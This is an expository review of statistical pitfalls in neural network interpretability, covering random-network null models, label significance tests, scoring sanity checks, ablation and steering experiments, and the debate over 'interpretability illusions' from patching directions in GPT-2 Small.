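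A control task changes the labels and keeps the network the same, whereas *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends changing the network. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of places they tested.

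The paper's test runs the complete method on the trained network and on *B* versions of it with random weights. If *k* of these score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

(1 + *k*) ÷ (*B* + 1)

The random networks go through the same search for the best explanation, so the comparison accounts for it. The number of random versions limits how small the p-value can be. With 100, it can't go below 1/101, or 0.0099. If we apply the same formula to the ten rotations that Zhou and colleagues made of each network, the smallest possible value is 1/11, or 0.09, however large the drop in detectors. Twenty rotations would have allowed a p-value below 0.05.

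The paper applies the test to probes in three experiments, each with 100 randomised models. In BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on randomised versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech did better than probes on the randomised versions only in the middle layers.

In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's representations of their names. The random versions of the model kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above. Probes explained about 45% of the variance in location from the embeddings alone, and still explained 38% after all the random layers. The trained model's last layers scored about 25 standard deviations higher than this.

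Much of the answer can be predicted from the words themselves, and the random layers preserve the words' identity, as they did in the SAE experiments on random transformers. The test therefore measures how much training has added, and a layer can fail it and still contain the information.

So the right null model depends on the claim being tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests shuffling the labels, rotating a layer, re-randomising only some of the layers, and using partly trained versions of the network. A higher score with the real labels than with shuffled ones would support neither part of Hypothesis 2, since any unit that responds to image content could achieve that.

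### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Even a score that beats every null model may not single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mainly argues that most interpretability questions are non-identifiable, meaning that several incompatible answers fit the evidence equally well. Units 3 and 17 in Mu and Andreas's list may be an example. The best three-label formula for unit 17 is "auditorium OR conference center OR movie theater", and the formula for unit 3 differs only in replacing the conference centre with an indoor theatre stage. After looking at the images, though, Mu and Andreas describe unit 3 as a detector of screens and unit 17 as a detector of flat areas. Auditoriums have both, so scene labels can hardly distinguish the two descriptions.

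Some researchers may expect better methods to solve these problems without a general statistical framework. The paper argues that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe capacity, are statistical remedies introduced one at a time. Others would choose the simplest explanation that fits. The paper accepts simplicity as a criterion but notes that two explanations can be equally simple. It also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. This is sensible, because a researcher browsing top images for ideas doesn't need a significance test, but the exemption would not cover the claim that a layer's units are special.

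A test can also be too strict. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) responds to an earlier warning about explanations that only appear to work. It argues that the warning's definition of an illusion can also cover intuitive and desirable explanations. Random-network tests could similarly reject accurate labels, because the single-word latents of random transformers can have accurate labels too.

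### Significance tests for unit labels

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* introduces INVERT, a method that tests whether a unit's label could be a coincidence. It scores a label by how well the unit separates images with the concept from images without it, measured by AUROC. AUROC is equivalent to the rank-sum test statistic, so every label gets a p-value. For one unit in a vision transformer, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while all of INVERT's own labels had p-values below 0.005.

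However, INVERT picks the best of many labels, and an ordinary p-value does not account for that selection. The images come from ImageNet's validation set, which has 1,000 classes of 50 images each and 473 broader categories. For a class unrelated to the unit, the AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The highest of 1,000 such values averages 0.63, which has an ordinary p-value of about 0.001. We should therefore expect the best label to have a p-value below 0.005 even for a unit that responds to nothing in particular.

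The real scores are far higher than this. For a unit in ResNet18, the formula "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" has an AUROC of 0.96, and a search of any plausible size could not produce that score by chance. But the null model again assumes that the unit's activations are independent of the concept. The face-selective units in random AlexNets passed a rank-sum test too, so passing shows that a unit is related to a concept, not that it learned the concept or detects it reliably.

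Testing a method on units whose meaning is known is more informative. Each output unit of a classifier stands for a known class, so researchers can check whether the method names it correctly. INVERT named 73% to 87% of the output units correctly in three ImageNet classifiers, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. In two networks that outline objects in images, both methods were right at least 95% of the time. The classifiers put Network Dissection at a disadvantage because it was designed for convolutional units and needs outlines of the concepts. It's also unclear how far success on output units carries over to hidden units, which may not correspond to any single concept.

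### Sanity checks on the scores

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests the scoring methods themselves. Its missing labels test deletes half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. Its extra labels test adds random labels, which makes the concept too broad. A usable score should fall in both cases. Only five of 18 scores passed: IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score and AUPRC, a relative of AUROC that gives more weight to rare concepts.

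AUROC is not among them. Suppose a unit responds more strongly to every picture of a lamp than to any other picture, and lamps appear in 1% of pictures. Its AUROC is 1. If we delete half of the lamp labels, the unlabelled lamps make up about 0.5% of the pictures now counted as having no lamp. The unit still responds more strongly to a labelled lamp than to any other picture in that group, except the unlabelled lamps, which the labelled lamp outranks half the time on average. The AUROC therefore falls only to 0.9975. The IoU of a mask that covers exactly the lamp pictures would fall from 1 to 0.5.

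The same work also rejects correlations computed on a mixture of top and random examples, which is how many studies of language models score explanations. Suppose a unit is active on 1% of inputs, and its label describes those inputs plus another 9%. Over all inputs, the correlation between label and activity is 0.30. In a sample where half the inputs activate the unit and half are random, most of the inputs that the label wrongly describes are missing, so the correlation rises to 0.91 even though the label is ten times too broad. This sampling probably helps random directions and random networks score well, although it raises the scores of trained units too.

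A good interpretability score must pass both tests, but passing them is not enough. IoU passes both and still depends on the activation threshold and on how common the concept is.

### Top examples and the full range

Bau and colleagues showed raters only the 15 strongest patches per unit, although a conv5 unit has about 50,000 active positions across Broden. If 15 randomly sampled active positions all showed lamps, we could be 95% confident that lamps make up at least 82% of the unit's active area. We can't infer any such minimum from the 15 strongest patches, and raters could judge a random sample just as quickly.

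Judging directions by their top examples can favour different ones than judging them over the whole dataset. The rotated head detector described earlier did well on its top patches but worse than the best unit over the whole dataset. The whole-dataset comparison is better evidence on whether units are special, because clustering in the data alone can make top examples coherent.

Simply lowering the activation threshold doesn't give a neutral view of the full range, however. When the painting unit described earlier matched "brown" at a looser threshold, part of the change may have been arithmetic. Suppose paintings cover 0.5% of pixels and brown covers 10%, and compare two thresholds:

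| Unit's active share | Active area on paintings | Active area on brown | IoU for paintings | IoU for brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 10% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Loosening the threshold changes the unit's label from "painting" to "brown", although the unit is no more selective for brown than before. The unit still covers every painting, but its active area is now ten times the total area of the paintings, so its IoU for paintings can be at most 0.10. The larger active area also raises the maximum IoU for brown from 0.05 to 0.5.

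*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) computes IoU using only activations between a lower and an upper limit, so a unit's weak responses can have a different label from its strong ones. Applying this method to the painting unit would show whether "brown" describes only its weaker responses. Pearson correlation uses the activations themselves, without a threshold, though a few very large values can dominate it. Repeating the rotation of conv5 with correlation instead of IoU would show whether the units' advantage extends beyond the top 0.5% of their activations.

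## Whether networks use the units that look interpretable

An interpretability score compares a unit's activations with a label. A unit could score perfectly and still have no effect on the output, because the next layer might give it no weight. To find out whether a network uses a unit, researchers have to change its activation and see what happens to the output. They can ablate the unit, usually by setting its activation to zero, steer it by raising its activation, or patch it by replacing its activation with the one it had on a different input.

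### Removing units from a scene classifier

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 365 scene categories. They removed units by setting their outputs to zero, without retraining the network, and measured how accurately the network could still tell one category from all the others. Guessing scores 50% on this test. Using training images, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much accuracy fell when each was removed alone. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on new images.

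For ski resorts, the four most important units were detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Ski resorts against all other scenes | All 365 categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing only the four most important units lowered ski resort accuracy to 64.0%. Results for the other categories were similar. On average, removing the 20 units most important to a category lowered its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

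Each category thus depends on a few units, which it can share with many other categories. The 365 lists of 20 units have 7,300 entries, and there are 512 units, so the average unit is on about 14 lists. Units that ranked in the top four for more categories were also more interpretable, meaning that they matched a concept more closely as measured by IoU. This makes sense if the labels are right, since a snow detector can help recognize any snowy scene.

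However, the researchers chose the ski resort units by their effect and looked at their labels afterwards. The result shows that important units are often interpretable, but not how often a unit's label predicts what it does.

### Switching units on and off in an image generator

In the same work, Bau and colleagues also chose units by label and tested the effect of removing them. They ranked the units in one layer of a network that generates pictures of churches by how well each matched the trees in the pictures. Removing the 20 units that matched best reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

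They also forced the 20 best door units to high activations at chosen positions. This added doors to buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never to trees or the sky.

These results are good evidence that the labels are meaningful in the causal sense, because the units were labeled before they were changed and the labels correctly predicted the effects. But nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must produce trees too. The researchers also changed 20 units at a time, which would work equally well if the network represented trees along a direction spread over those units.

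### Class selectivity and overall accuracy

Two years earlier, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* had cast doubt on the importance of selective units. It measured a unit's class selectivity as

(*a* − *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the unit's average activation on its preferred class and *b* its average activation on all other classes. A unit that averages 9 on its preferred class and 1 elsewhere scores 0.8.

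The researchers then ablated units one at a time and measured how much the network's loss on test images increased. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity and importance were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than others. The researchers warned that studying highly selective units "may be misleading", but they measured selectivity only for classes and left open whether the result applies to features such as lamps.

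Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy barely reflects damage to single categories. They removed a unit that responds to beds from conv5 of an AlexNet trained on 365 scene categories. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for the waterfall category by 50 points. If no other category changed, that would lower overall accuracy by only 50 ÷ 365 = 0.14 points.

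The two studies are compatible. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, but more to the category that suffered most. Units with a higher concept IoU showed the same pattern, though concept IoU was less strongly linked than class selectivity to damage in a single category.

They also tested whether a unit's concept labels can predict which category it matters to most. They trained a simple classifier on units from three AlexNets, using each unit's IoU with all 1,198 concepts as input, and tested it on units from two others. It was right for 38.67% of units, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 categories. A classifier based on class selectivity was right for 38.08%. The difference is only three of the 512 test units, so concept labels were about as informative as selectivity.

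### Removing random directions instead

For more than half of conv5's units, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points. But the largest drop among 365 categories will look bad after almost any disturbance, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions for comparison. They applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, set one rotated coordinate to zero and reversed the rotation. The rotation and its reversal don't change accuracy by themselves, so any drop comes from removing the direction.

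In AlexNet's conv5 and a late layer of ResNet18, removing a unit did more damage to the worst-affected category than removing a random direction. Removing a unit also lowered overall accuracy more, but the difference was tiny.

This pattern arises because a random direction in 256 dimensions has a weight of around 1/16 on each unit. Removing that direction subtracts about 1/16 × 1/16 = 1/256 of the bed unit's own activation and adds a small disturbance from the other units' activations. Removing the bed unit does all the damage to bedrooms at once, while removing a random direction does a little damage to many categories.

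This is the causal counterpart of the rotation experiment on conv5. Under Hypothesis 1, removing a random direction should have damaged particular categories about as much as removing a unit, but it didn't. The result supports Hypothesis 2's claim about axes, at least for these two image networks, but it doesn't show whether learned directions between the axes would matter even more than units.

Training can make units both less interpretable and less important to individual categories. When Zhou and colleagues randomly switched off half of conv5's units in each training batch, the layer ended up with far fewer concept detectors, and removing any one unit reduced accuracy on any category much less. Class-specific information was now spread across the units, and the network's accuracy fell by 2%.

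### Changing behaviour through an unused pathway

Steering or patching along a direction can produce exactly the expected behaviour even if the network never uses that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network of three hidden units. For an input *x*, the hidden layer is (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, which equals *x*. Unit 1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and unit 2 can affect the output but is always zero, so only unit 3 passes the input on.

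To patch along a direction *v* of length 1, a researcher measures the activations along *v* in two runs and replaces the first run's value with the second's. Everything perpendicular to *v* stays the same. The table shows what happens when the first input is 1, the second is 5, and *v* lies halfway between the axes of units 1 and 2.

| Run | Hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
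| Input 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, unit 3 patched | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, direction *v* patched | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Input 1, direction *v* removed | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 |

Patching along *v* copies part of the difference between the inputs from unit 1 into unit 2, which affects the output. The network then behaves as if its input were 5, but through a normally inactive pathway. Ablation can mislead in the same way, because removing *v* reduces the output to zero, just as removing unit 3 would.

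Patching unit 1 or unit 2 alone changes nothing in this network. Only patching a direction that combines them produces the false result, so intervening on single units is more reliable here than intervening on arbitrary directions.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model. They gave it unfinished sentences that name two people and then describe one giving something to the other. The model should predict the recipient's name as the next word. Earlier work had shown that the model uses the order of the two names. The researchers searched for a direction that would make the model prefer the wrong name when they patched in activations from a sentence with the names in the opposite order.

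They searched both the neurons of an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task and the residual stream just after that layer. The MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. They then repeated each patch using only the part of the direction that later computations read. For the residual stream, they approximated this as the part that three attention heads read when copying the correct name.

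| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the correct name | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that is read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that is read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

(The preference is a difference in log-odds, so a reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

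Patching the whole MLP layer didn't weaken the preference, yet patching one direction within it nearly halved it. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the rest of the network never reads, as it would if the patch had opened an unused pathway. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test. The strongest evidence is that the researchers found a direction with an even larger effect in a version of the MLP layer with random weights, which can't have learned to represent the order of the names.

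### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues object to calling this an illusion. They see such pathways as part of how a network represents information across many units, and think interpretability methods should be able to discover them.

Their example of a good explanation that fails the test for an illusion is unit 3 of the three-unit network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the unread part of its axis leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the test would classify unit 3 as an illusion.

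This objection depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues define patching along a direction using a vector of length 1. If we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1 and patch again, the output is 5, so unit 3 passes. But the misleading direction *v* also passes, because only one direction in the hidden layer affects a single output, and *v* and unit 3 have the same component along it. The example therefore can't show whether the test detects false results, though it does show how they can arise. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this small network, since rotating the hidden layer would make *v* look like the faithful direction.

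Wu and colleagues' second objection is that a patch which switches only 4.2% of answers has failed to find anything. Log-odds can fall by a large fraction without any change in behaviour. For example, they halve when the probability of the correct name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 starts with odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name, and a 46.7% reduction in log-odds lowers these to about 6 to 1. That is a real change, even though the answer usually stays the same.

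Their criticism of another experiment, on factual recall, is more convincing. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, so a direction might have just returned the second fact's answer. Makelov and colleagues avoided this problem in the experiment with names by testing the directions on sentences with new names and wording.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names, they got similar results. Intervening in the residual stream switched about 70% of answers, compared with 4% in the MLP layer. So the two groups disagree mostly about how to describe the MLP result. Either way, changing a network's behaviour by intervening along a direction isn't enough to show that the network normally uses that direction.

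The repeat also supports the view that concepts lie along directions spread over many units. Patching along a direction in the combined output of a layer's attention heads switched about 48% of answers, but patching along a direction within any single head switched none.

### Recent experiments with random controls

Experiments on current models often compare a chosen direction with a random one. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) explains why. In a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the chosen one. If researchers push the activations equally far along both, any difference in the result must come from the direction and not from the size of the push.

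*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction from a language model's residual stream at every layer. The researchers had fitted the direction to a type of response that they call derailing. They did this twice, using a different half of their examples to fit the direction each time:

| | Nothing removed | Fitted direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 21 of 50 responses derailed | 9 | 19 |
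| Second half | 23 of 50 responses derailed | 5 | 23 |

The two fitted directions had a cosine of 0.82, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of examples. Removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses, but hardly affected how many derailed. *Angular Steering* (2025) steers models by rotating their activations within a plane. Rotating them within planes defined by two random directions had little or no effect in five of six models and erratic effects in the sixth.

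Random directions clearly fail these causal tests, which counts against Hypothesis 1 for language models, but single units can fail them too. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) tested both units and directions in a language model with specially designed layers. Removing a readable unit that separated function words such as "the" from content words changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. Removing the corresponding direction from the layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction did. The ratio was 228 for the direction corresponding to a unit that marked sentence boundaries. The researchers conclude that training distributes each feature over many units, so no single unit is necessary.

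These multiples are less impressive than they look. A random direction in a layer with hundreds of dimensions carries less than 1% of the squared activation on average, so removing it can cause almost no loss. Removing a direction along which activations vary widely could do far more damage, whether or not that direction has a meaning. A better control would match the amount of activation removed.

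Other studies use random units as the control. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) ablated units that it had identified as important for syntax. In the model's hidden states, the resulting loss of accuracy was "virtually indistinguishable" from the loss caused by ablating random units. In the attention and MLP layers, ablating random units reduced accuracy by less than 1%. If these hidden states are the residual stream, the symmetry argument predicts the hidden-state result.

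*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranked an image classifier's channels by how strongly they focused on the tail of one Birman cat, then removed channels while the network classified other Birmans. With 70% of channels gone, the network assigned the correct breed a probability of 0.61 when the tail channels were removed first, 0.83 when channels were removed in random order, and 0.88 when the tail channels were removed last. A ranking based on one part of one image thus predicted which channels mattered for the whole class.

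Interventions on face-selective units have also had the effects expected from their label. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), steering 15% of a model's face-selective units towards faces made the model report a face for nearly every image. Suppressing the top 10% impaired its recognition of faces.

### When the label fits but the effect doesn't

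A neuron's label can also fail to predict the effect of removing the neuron. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) identified 27,122 neurons that distinguish literary prose from AI-written text. Removing these neurons often improved the model's prose, so a neuron that responds to good prose in the input evidently need not help the model produce it.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found something similar in a model that controls a robot. In one set of tasks, the best feature for each concept identified the tasks involving that concept with 100% accuracy. But in another set, removing features chosen for their match with a concept left the robot's success rate at 93%, while removing features chosen for their correlation with the robot's movements lowered it by 14 points.

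A unit's activity level can be equally misleading. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) found many units that were highly active during a task but unimportant for it. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that the most active features in the late layers of a vision transformer tend to work against the correct classification.

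A component that matters for a task may not be specific to it. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) selected the five attention heads in GPT-2 Small whose removal most disrupted a copying task. On new examples, removing them disrupted copying more than removing random heads or heads from the same layers (p = 0.001 for both, about the lowest value possible with 1,000 random draws). But when damage to copying was compared with damage to an unrelated arithmetic task, the five heads were hard to distinguish from random ones (p = 0.078, and p = 0.274 in a larger repeat). The ablations therefore don't justify calling them "copying heads".
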